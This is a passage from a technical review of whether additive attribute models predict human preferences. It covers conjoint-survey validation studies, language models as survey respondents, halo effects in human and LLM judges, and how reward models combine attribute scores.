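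In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes as a benchmark. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and analyzed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Respondents judged invented applicants who varied in sex, age, country of origin, education, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. The formats showed one applicant or two, in a table or a paragraph, and one format forced a choice between two applicants. A separate group of university students and staff took the forced-choice version.

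In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia had a rejection rate 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the rate by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in the country made little difference. The surveys matched these effects to varying degrees:

| Survey format | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation with real votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
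|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | – |
| Two applicants, text | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| One applicant, text | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Students and staff, forced choice | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | – |

The gaps are differences between 21 attribute effects in the survey and the same effects in the referendums. The best format came within 2 points on average and almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, even though the votes and the survey were more than ten years apart. The format most like the leaflets, a text description of one applicant, did much worse. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that respondents paid less attention to it. In this format, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, which shrinks all the estimated effects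 toward zero.

However, the average gap can be small even when a format misses an important effect, because most of the real effects were close to zero. The text format with one applicant had an average gap of only 4 points, even though it showed no significant effect of origin and so missed the main pattern in the votes.

More importantly for additivity, the study mainly checks the effects of single attributes, not predictions for particular new combinations, and its benchmark is an additive regression. If voters had been especially hard on Turkish applicants with little education, for example, both the survey and the benchmark would have averaged over that interaction, and their main effects could still have agreed.

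The correlations come closer to testing whole profiles. Hainmueller and colleagues added up the survey's attribute effects for each real applicant and correlated the totals with the share of votes against that applicant. The best survey format reached a correlation of 0.44. An additive model fitted to the referendums reached only 0.58, so most of the survey's shortfall from a perfect correlation would remain even with the best additive weights. Interactions, local differences and chance may each account for part of the remaining variation, but the study doesn't separate them. The survey also underestimated rejections, predicting that about 21% of the real applicants would be rejected when 37% were.

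### Predicting whether parents vaccinate

Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, compared predictions with the decisions of individual people. They surveyed Dutch parents of newborns about vaccination against hepatitis B, which the national program did not yet offer to all children. Each parent made four choices between two scenarios, which differed in what parents knew about the risks, who vouched for the vaccine, who spread a story about a child in hospital, and whether friends vaccinated their children. The researchers fitted an additive model, used it to predict each parent's decision in a realistic scenario, and later offered the parents the vaccine. They could compare predictions with decisions for 247 parents:

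| | Accepted the vaccine | Did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted to accept** | 191 | 33 |
| **Predicted to refuse** | 17 | 6 |

The model correctly predicted the choices of 197 parents, or 80%. In an earlier study of chlamydia screening, the figure was 81%. But 84% of the parents accepted the vaccine, so predicting that everyone would accept would have been right more often than the model. Of the 23 parents the model predicted would refuse, only 6 (26%) did, and a random selection of 23 parents would have included about 4 who refused. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.09 and not significantly different from zero.

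The realistic scenario differed from the survey scenarios more than an untested combination usually does, because two sources vouched for the vaccine and two spread the hospital story. Each survey scenario named only one source of each kind, so Lambooij and colleagues added the values of the two sources in each pair. Two sources may well carry less than twice the weight of one, but the survey choices could not show this.

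The poor result still can't be attributed to additivity. Few parents refused the offer, so there was little variation to predict, and the accompanying letter about insurance against harm from the study may have put some parents off. Lambooij and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a decision that divides people more evenly.

### The same interaction under two mixes

The attribute effects in the Swiss study are average marginal component effects. An average marginal component effect is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over respondents and over the other attributes of the profile and its rivals. It is a main effect measured in choice shares, so it depends on the mix of profiles, like the main effect of warmth in the earlier example. With one other attribute that matters, it is

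average effect = sum over the other attribute's levels of (share of profiles with that level) × (effect at that level)

Suppose that a caveat raises an answer's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points if the answer is speculative and lowers it by 8 points if the answer states settled facts. Two mixes of answers then give these averages:

| Mix of answers | Average effect of a caveat (points) |
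|---|---|
| 50% speculative, 50% settled | 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = +2 |
| 10% speculative, 90% settled | 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 8 = −6 |

The average falls by 8 points, which is the interaction (20 points) times the change in the share of speculative answers (0.4). Without an interaction, changing that share would not affect the average.

Most conjoint studies make every level of an attribute equally common. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% did this for all attributes. The resulting profiles can be very unrealistic. In a survey by Ono and Burden about the gender of political candidates, two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of 296 real Republican legislators.

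De la Cuesta and colleagues offer two remedies. Researchers who have not yet run the survey can show profiles at realistic rates. Those who already have data can fit a model with all two-way interactions and then average the effects over a realistic mix:

average effect = effect at the baseline levels + sum of (interaction with each other level) × (realistic share of that level)

This formula needs only the share of each level, not of each combination, but it assumes no three-way interactions. It also includes interactions between the two profiles in a choice.

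A simpler idea is to give each judgment a weight equal to its profile's realistic share divided by its share in the survey. This wastes a lot of data. To turn the first mix in the table into the second, judgments of speculative answers get a weight of 0.2 and judgments of settled ones a weight of 1.8. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is 61% of the actual number here. If ten independent attributes each needed the same correction, 1,000 judgments would be worth about seven.

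When each attribute's levels were equally common, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, so it seemed not to matter. De la Cuesta and colleagues estimated that it raised the chance by 5.69 points with the attributes of real Democratic legislators and lowered it by 1.98 points with those of real Republicans. For presidential candidates, being a woman lowered the chance by about 2.4 points with equally common levels and by a similar amount with either realistic mix, because gender interacted little with the other attributes.

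The estimates for Congress are less certain than they look. The original survey did not show realistic profiles, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with two-way interactions and simulated the results of a realistic survey, assuming the model was true. When they reweighted the estimates from the actual answers, the Democratic figure was similar, at 6.17 points, but the margins of error were much wider. For both offices together, the effect was 2.84 points with the Democratic mix (95% interval −0.20 to 5.87) and −2.87 with the Republican one (−6.39 to 0.63), so neither effect differs significantly from zero.

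The Democratic figure for Congress differs from the original because of many small interactions rather than one large one. The candidate's party accounts for less than a fifth of the difference. Security policy makes one of the largest contributions, 1.6 points, because actual Democrats are far from evenly split on it, even though the interaction is modest. Small interactions, like those in the survey on AI regulation, can therefore add up when many attributes shift at once.

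The amount of other information can matter in the same way. In a survey by Erik Peterson, sharing a respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 62 percentage points when respondents saw each of the other facts about the candidates 20% of the time, but by only 38 points when they saw each one 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from learning the candidates' positions on abortion and public spending.

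An additive reward model has the same problem. A weight for caveats fitted to the first mix above would be positive, which is wrong on average for the second mix. Training a language model on the reward can itself change the mix. Refitting the weight to the new mix would correct the average but not the individual predictions, since the resulting 6-point penalty would be off by 18 points for speculative answers. The developer has to include the interaction in the model to get both kinds of answer right.

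### Language models as conjoint respondents

Developers often use language models instead of people to label the data for reward models, as in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. Such labels can teach a reward model how people combine attributes only if the labeling model combines them in the same way. Market researchers and political scientists have begun to test whether language models do this, because they want to replace survey respondents with them.

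Some results are encouraging. According to *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026), Brand and colleagues found that language models' answers to conjoint surveys were statistically comparable to people's, and that training the models on earlier surveys made the answers more similar. *Your Reviews Replicate You* describes simulated customers built from the posts of 200 Reddit users. In 163 cases where a user had compared two versions of one attribute, such as two types of monitor panel, the simulation predicted the user's preference from the user's earlier posts alone. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, which corresponds to 143 correct predictions, but gives the count as 149.

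These comparisons involved one attribute at a time. The simulated customers then chose between whole monitors, but nobody checked those choices against the real users' choices. The design also paired each monitor with its opposite on all five attributes. As explained earlier, two-way interactions cancel out in such pairs, so the choices could not have revealed whether the simulated customers' preferences had such interactions.

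Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, ran a more demanding test by repeating six published conjoint studies with five language models. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and the same profiles to judge. The models usually got the direction of the average effects right, but often not their size. The typical error often exceeded 5 percentage points, the median effect in a set of highly cited conjoint studies.

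The models did worse on conditional effects, meaning the effect of one attribute at a given level of another or within a given group of respondents. Errors in predicting these effects carry over to any interaction calculated from them. Results also varied between models by more than sampling error would explain.

All five models in Hung and colleagues' study passed a test of how often chosen profiles had each attribute level, but the test was easy. Suppose 55% of the profiles people choose have one level of a two-level attribute. For a model with exactly the opposite preference, the figure would be 45%, a distance of 0.07 on the study's scale, where anything reliably below 0.3 passed. Every model failed the test of predicting individual choices, which required a score of at least 0.7, but that threshold may have been too high. When one option leads by less than about 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry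 scale, even a perfect model of the respondent would be right less than 70% of the time.

Hung and colleagues deliberately used inexpensive models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may do better. The results could also overstate the tested models' ability, because their training data may have included descriptions of the published studies.

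Other recent experiments point to errors in the weights as well as the interactions. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models make choices for travelers and calculated how much extra the models would pay for each feature. The amounts were generally higher than in studies of people and changed with the wording of the prompt. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion would not correct these amounts, because willingness to pay is a feature's weight divided by the weight of price. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models a survey experiment on how accurate people think information is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the effect sizes and the interactions between factors varied between models.

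Language models are also more consistent than people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares language models' choices with those people made in a field experiment about jobs. The share of people who accept a job offer rises gradually as the offer improves, but the paper found that language models tend to switch abruptly from one option to the other and then repeat their choice. A reward model trained on these models' choices would learn a large difference in reward between options that people choose about equally often. It could still rank the options correctly, but it would mispredict the share of people who choose each one.

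*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) proposes correcting a language model's choices with a small sample of human ones. The method learns to predict the human choice from the options' attributes and the language model's choice, then applies the correction to many cases that no person has judged. If human choices depend on an interaction between attributes that the language model's choices don't reflect, the correction can add it only when the human sample includes enough of the relevant combinations. Researchers therefore still have to decide which combinations people should judge.

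## Whether attribute scorers stay accurate in new combinations

In a conjoint study, the researcher knows each profile's attribute levels, such as a laptop's weight, because they chose them. A reward model has to estimate attributes such as accuracy, warmth or brevity from a text, and its score for one attribute may shift when another changes. For example, an accuracy scorer might rate a confident answer above a hesitant one that makes the same claims.

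The harm from this shift depends on whether it is constant. Suppose people value each point of accuracy at 2 and don't care about tone. If a confident tone adds 0.5 to every accuracy score, the reward for every confident answer is 1 point too high. A developer who also scores confidence can correct this by giving it a weight of −1, and a regression on people's overall judgments would recover that weight. But suppose a confident tone hides mistakes, adding 0.5 to the accuracy scores of wrong answers only. A weight of −1 would then correct the rewards for confident wrong answers but penalize confident right ones. No choice of weights can fix both, because the scorer has introduced an interaction between tone and accuracy that doesn't exist in people's preferences.

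### Halo effects in human ratings

The halo effect, a term psychologists have used since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920, is a rater's tendency to let a general impression, or an impression of one quality, influence ratings of other qualities. Ratings of two qualities can also rise together because the qualities themselves do. For example, careful writers tend to be both accurate and clear. To detect a halo effect, a researcher therefore has to know the true levels of the qualities, or change one quality and see whether ratings of another change.

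Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models of the time, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

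| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of answer in the opposite order to the researchers. Cautious answers did contain fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the differences among their three figures could be due to chance, but the gap between 2% and 25% for assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

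In a second test, relevance affected judgments of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Halo effects in language-model judges

Language models now do much of this scoring, and researchers have tested them for the same weakness. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs plain correct answers with wrong ones that sound more certain, such as "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted verdicts by 8 to 14 percentage points under the most susceptible of three judging methods, but by at most 2 points under the least susceptible. The judges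 compared whole answers, so some of the shift may reflect a preference for confident prose rather than a misreading of the facts.

Information outside the text can have a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), ratings of business models changed by 12 to 13 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed them. Some of this change may be justified, because an investor's support may be slight evidence that a business is sound.

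In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, marked 977 Portuguese practice essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left among a judge's five marks after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

These figures at first seemed higher than those for trained human raters, but the humans had marked different essays on different traits. When the models marked the same English essays as the humans, the comparison reversed:

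| Essay set | Language models (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the measure depends heavily on how the analyst fits the model. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in an analysis without the language models.

Asking about each competency in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among the six cheapest models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method for the same reason. Separate requests keep one mark from influencing the next, but the judge reads the whole text each time, so a confident tone can still affect the accuracy mark.

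Some judges may hardly use the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which the researchers reversed the criterion's meaning but kept the response the same. The verdict reversed for only 17% of responses by one model and 32% of those by another. Even a perfect judge would not always reverse its verdict, since an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives the wrong dose". Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty. Still, rates this low suggest that many verdicts reflected a general impression of the response.

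A scorer can correlate highly with the right attribute and still be influenced by another, as *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) points out. Suppose accuracy and clarity are independent and equally variable, and an accuracy scorer computes accuracy + 0.5 × clarity. Its scores correlate 0.89 with true accuracy and only 0.45 with clarity, but it can score a clearer answer above a slightly more accurate one.

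Some attributes are also harder to detect than others. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of existing reward models. For the reward model with the best average, the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless responses 91% of the time but correct from incorrect ones only 73%. Their 91% accuracy on complexity is weak evidence that they could detect it. Classifiers for five other reward models scored exactly 90.9%, probably by giving nearly every response the more common label.

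### Perceived attributes and measured ones

If readers misjudge accuracy, a scorer that measures it perfectly may predict their preferences worse than one that makes the same mistakes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that perceptions matter. It analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so Chen and colleagues could compare ratings of different answers to the same request.

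They asked whether people who called an attribute important also rewarded it more, and they measured each attribute in three ways. The first was a simple text feature, such as the frequency of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. The second combined twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of the attribute. The third was how other participants, on average, perceived the language model that wrote the response. With all three in one analysis, the average estimates were these:

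| Measure of the attribute | Link between stated priority and rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combined text features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

An estimate of 0.85 means that if one person's relative priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher than another's, a one-standard-deviation increase in that attribute raises the first person's rating by 0.85 points more than the second's, on a 100-point scale. This is a modest effect. By comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in length, which the survey didn't ask about, went with a rating 5.6 points higher.

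The text features mostly failed to capture what people perceived. The factuality feature had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01 on a standardized scale), while length had a stronger one (0.09). The fault lay at least partly in the attribute scores, but an analyst who had only the text features might have concluded that people don't know what they want. The link between priorities and perceptions was also specific to the matching attribute. In an analysis of perceptions alone, the average estimate fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute.

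Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict that weight. Yet adding any kind of personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

The third measure is seriously limited for studying new combinations because it gives every response from a language model the same score. It can't show whether people perceive accuracy differently in a warm answer and a cold one. The averages for the seven attributes were also strongly correlated across models, with a mean correlation of 0.92. After Chen and colleagues removed the part common to all seven, the estimate fell to 0.29. Averaging over many people makes this measure more reliable than a score for a single response, which may explain some of its advantage. The difference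 between 0.85 and 0.00 is statistically clear, but the middle estimate can't be reliably distinguished from either. Participants described only the response they had chosen, after the conversation was over, and the data date from late 2023.

Scorers trained on readers' perceptions may predict ratings better, but they will also learn to miss confidently stated mistakes, as the crowdworkers did. Experts who check the facts can provide better accuracy scores, but the resulting reward may differ from ordinary users' judgments.

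### Correct verdicts with unequal influence

A judge can sort every response correctly on every criterion and still distort the total. This can happen when criteria differ in reward gain, as Fan and colleagues call the gap between average scores for meeting and missing a criterion. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 15, 15 and 36, which is about as uneven as the gains of Mistral-7B. Response A meets the first two criteria and response B meets only the third. Counting a missed criterion as 0, their rewards are

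A: (15 + 15 + 0)/3 = 10

B: (0 + 0 + 36)/3 = 12

B wins although A meets more criteria and the judge has made no mistake. It was simply more confident about the third criterion. Fan and colleagues split A's lead over B into three parts:

lead = base signal + imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the lead would be if every criterion had the average gain of 22. A meets one more criterion than B, so the base signal is 22/3, or 7.3. The imbalance compares the gains of the criteria that only A meets with those of the criteria that only B meets. In this example, it is ((15 − 22) + (15 − 22) − (36 − 22))/3, or −9.3. The residual covers the differences between individual scores and the judge's typical scores, and is 0 here. The three parts add up to a lead of −2.

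The imbalance can also help. If A had met the third criterion and one other, its lead over a response that met only the remaining criterion would have been larger than the base signal. In tests with Mistral-7B, the judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response and 86.4% when it favored the worse one. Making all the gains equal removes this benefit as well as the harm and, as explained earlier, magnifies noise. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses, which produced the best rankings of the methods they compared.

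Replacing the scores with yes-or-no verdicts would make all gains equal if the verdicts were always right. Mistral-7B's verdicts were sometimes wrong, and they ranked only 31% of response groups entirely correctly, compared with 75% for its original scores. Yes-or-no verdicts also produce many ties.

If each criterion's gain is constant across responses, unequal gains act like unequal weights, and fitting the weights to overall judgments can correct for them. The correction fails if a criterion's gain depends on another attribute. For example, a judge may be confident about a dose in a short answer but unsure about the same dose in a long one, and averaging the gain over all responses would hide this difference.

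### Image models and unseen pairs

With text, it is hard to test scorers on new combinations because nobody knows the exact clarity or warmth of an answer. Image collections with a label for every attribute avoid this problem. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models to recognize attributes such as shape, size and color, leaving some combinations out of the training images. Nearly every model was perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, the accuracy of a standard network and two modified versions was much lower:

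| Image collection | One shared network | Separate first layer per attribute | Separate network per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| I-RAVEN | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| CLEVR | 25% | 54% | 54% |

These figures count an image as correct only if the model gets every attribute right, which makes the failures look worse than they would for a single scorer. A model that recognized each of four attributes 80% of the time, independently, would score 41%.

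Separate networks helped because recognizing shape, for example, depended less on color, but they didn't solve the problem. The models did better when the new images had more in common with the training images. In two collections, most models were nearly perfect as long as every pair of attribute levels had occurred somewhere in training, even if the full combination had not.

The main lesson for reward models is that a scorer can score familiar combinations accurately and fail on new ones. The sizes of these failures don't carry over to reward models, because the researchers systematically removed pairs of levels from the training images, whereas a language model has been trained on many confident falsehoods and hesitant truths before anyone trains it to score accuracy. Broad prior training doesn't guarantee success on new combinations, though, since image models pretrained on a large general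 collection usually did worse here than models trained from scratch. Text models can fail in the same way, as the sentence classifier that Mahajan and colleagues tested did.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

A developer can create the missing combinations by having a language model rewrite a response. If the rewrite changes only the tone, any change in the accuracy score is the scorer's error.

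Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) applied this idea to a classifier that scores how positive a film review is. They chose several sets of reviews, and in each successive set the long reviews were more likely to be positive. Comparing the scores of long and short reviews made the classifier look sensitive to length. But when they compared longer and shorter versions of the same review, length had almost no effect on the score, so the classifier was responding to the sentiment.

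Rewrites often change more than they should. In another test, Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the first letter. It also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the opening vowel appeared to lower the reward. To correct for such changes, they rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared.

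This method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the intended change. Changes of tone can easily violate the first assumption. For example, making "this drug may help" more assertive gives "this drug helps", which is a stronger claim and may be false. A lower accuracy score would then be correct, and a second rewrite would not cancel the difference because it would restore the caution along with the tone.

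*VoirDire* (2026) divides the change in a judge's score after a rewrite into the effect of the intended change, the effect of accidental changes to the quality under test, the effect of other accidental changes, and noise. The accidental effects need not be zero, but they should be small compared with the intended one. Two kinds of check can help:

- *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the result with that of a harmless edit, because models may react to any change of wording. If a paraphrase moves the accuracy score as much as a change of tone does, there is no evidence that tone matters.
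- In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite changes the target property and preserves everything else. Such raters may have halo effects of their own, so people still need to check some of the rewrites.

Developers can also use rewrites to train reward models. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve or worsen one quality of an answer at a time, such as its factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. Because a rewrite may also change other attributes, such as length, they also paired the two versions with an unrelated question and labeled them as equally good. Neither version answers that question, so the reward model learns not to favor one for its length alone. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

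Like any one-at-a-time design, changing a single quality can miss errors that appear only in combination. Suppose an accuracy scorer gives these scores out of 10:

| | Cautious | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 8 | 8 |
| **Wrong** | 3 | 6 |

A developer who changes the tone of only correct answers will find that tone has no effect. The developer can detect the error only by also changing the tone of wrong answers and having someone confirm that both versions are equally wrong.

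## Weighted sums compared with flexible rules on preference data

The rule that combines attribute scores can be wrong even when every score is accurate. One way to test a weighted sum is to fit it and a more flexible rule to the same scores, then compare how well they predict overall judgments left out of the fitting.

A weighted sum gives each score a straight-line effect. An additive model with curves lets a medium-length answer be worth more than a short or a long one, but it still adds up the separate effects. A neural network can also let the effect of one score depend on another. If a network predicts better than a weighted sum, the whole gain may come from curves. There is evidence that the scores interact only if the network also predicts better than the additive model with curves.

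### Ten judges and simulated raters

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, made this comparison. Ten language-model judges scored 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Each judge scored one attribute, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or harmlessness. The overall ratings came from simulated people. A language model rated each answer while playing one of 14 personas, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, drawn at random. The researchers fitted each rule to 80% of the answers and tested it on the other 20%. These are the shares of the variation in ratings that each rule explained:

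| Rule | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, fixed scale | 0.353 |
| Average of ten judges, fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The network's R² was 0.003 higher than the additive model's. With 400 test answers, each R² has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference this small is no evidence of interactions, even though testing both rules on the same answers makes the comparison more precise. Noise might have hidden a larger difference, because neither rule took into account which persona had rated an answer. But when the researchers used the average rating of all 14 personas, both rules improved and the additive model scored slightly higher, 0.695 against 0.690.

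As Sprejer and colleagues describe it, the linear baseline was a regression on a single input, either the average of the ten scores or the best judge's score. It therefore fitted a slope and a constant, not ten weights. An ordinary weighted sum of the ten scores would probably have scored between 0.544 and 0.575, and the study can't show how much of that gap comes from separate weights and how much from curves.

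The scores themselves may also include some interactions. For example, the truthfulness judge's instructions cap the score at 0.9 out of 4 if any core claim is false, however accurate the rest of the answer is. This is close to a conjunctive rule, and a developer who scored each claim separately would have to build it into the rule for combining the scores.

The gain in R² can also be tiny when a sum makes large errors on rare combinations. Suppose a sum scores 99% of answers correctly and is off by 0.55 standard deviations on the other 1%. Correcting those errors would raise R² by only 0.01 × 0.55², or 0.003. The test answers were a random fifth of the data, so they had about the same mix of combinations as the training answers. A random split tests a rule on new answers but doesn't hold out any combination from training.

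### Judgments by real people

Simulated raters may combine attributes more simply than people do. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used real outcomes, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes readers gave a story. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including law, mathematics and fiction. Automated methods proposed criteria for each task, and programs and language models scored the texts against those criteria. The researchers then trained one neural network on the scores alone and another on both the scores and the text.

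The network that read the text predicted better than the one given only the scores, and the gap was largest in peer review and creative writing. The scores-only network could combine the criteria flexibly, so a better combination rule probably wouldn't have closed the gap. This comparison doesn't show how well a plain sum of the scores would have done.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, found evidence against the weighted sum. They studied hotel guests who rated features such as rooms and location as well as the whole stay, and reviewers who rated a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall score. Their method assumes only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, so it can fit curves, cutoffs and many kinds of interaction. It penalizes departures from a weighted sum and chooses the penalty's strength by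 cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting.

The method predicted hotel ratings better than a weighted sum in every dataset tested. It reduced the part of the error that isn't noise by up to 69%, but predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly because the ratings were so noisy. For example, if the noise has a variance of 1 and the rest of the error falls from 0.10 to 0.03, the total error falls by only about 6%. The method's advantage over the weighted sum could have come entirely from fitting curves to individual attributes.

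In reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a paper's contribution rating was by far the best predictor of its overall score, though its soundness and presentation ratings also mattered. Using a simplified model of the review process, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if all reviewers used the same rule to combine the three ratings into an overall score.

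The hotel guests and reviewers scored the criteria themselves, whereas Spangher and colleagues used programs and language models to score theirs. People's own ratings are better for detecting interactions, because noise in attribute scores hides interactions more than main effects.

Kitch and Shah also proved that for some preferences in which more of each criterion is never worse, even an additive model with curves and interaction terms has an error within a constant factor of that of random guessing. The proof doesn't show that such preferences are common, and Dawes's simulations suggest that sums usually approximate preferences well when more of each criterion is never worse.

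### Weights that change with the prompt

In one of the first studies of attribute-wise reward models for language models, Go and colleagues fitted one weight per feature and compared the result with a conventional reward model that reads the text directly. Each model picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, and the language model Claude 2 compared that pick with a random answer from the same 16. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, Claude preferred the feature-based model's pick 74% of the time and the conventional model's pick 59% of the time. Both models were built on the same language model, Flan-T5. With features from the stronger GPT-3.5, the feature-based model's rate was 81%. A weighted sum of a few named features can therefore compete with a much more flexible model, at least when both learn from 20,000 examples or fewer. The study wasn't designed to test combination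 rules, and it leaves open whether interactions between the features would have improved the sum.

ArmoRM, the model with 19 attribute heads, made the weights depend on the prompt:

reward = w₁(prompt) × s₁ + w₂(prompt) × s₂ + … + w₁₉(prompt) × s₁₉

When the weights depend on the prompt, the prompt interacts with each attribute. For example, brevity can count for more when someone asks for a quick answer. But for any one prompt the weights are fixed, and the reward is an ordinary weighted sum. Warmth therefore can't raise the reward for a plain answer and lower it for a detailed answer to the same prompt.

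ArmoRM's data also make it hard to study interactions between attributes. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the 569,000 training examples came from several public datasets, and each has labels for only some of the 19 attributes. Two attributes from different datasets may never be labeled on the same response.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, let the weights depend on the response as well. They used 19 attributes, nine of them about style, such as humor and politeness, and ten about values, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model rewrote Reddit comments to show more or less of each attribute, and small models learned to detect the attributes from these rewrites. The preference model then combined its own reading of a comment with a weighted mix of the small models' internal representations. Its task was to predict which of two comments had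 received more net votes. These were the average accuracies across 45 Reddit communities:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text without attributes | 83.7% |
| Text with attribute scores added | 84.0% |
| Text with weighted attribute representations | 84.9% |

The weights varied sensibly between communities. Verbosity mattered most in a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm was among the most important attributes in a forum for stories about malicious compliance. Because the weights depend on the comment, the model can represent interactions between attributes. But all three versions read the full text, so even the version without attributes can learn interactions. The gain of 1.2 points therefore measures the value of the attribute information rather than the advantage of a flexible rule over a weighted sum.

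Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra features: a response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. They also added products of these features with the model's representation of the text, but not products of one feature with another. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they added the features and the products at the same time, the comparison can't show how much the products contributed.

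### Equal weights and fitted priorities

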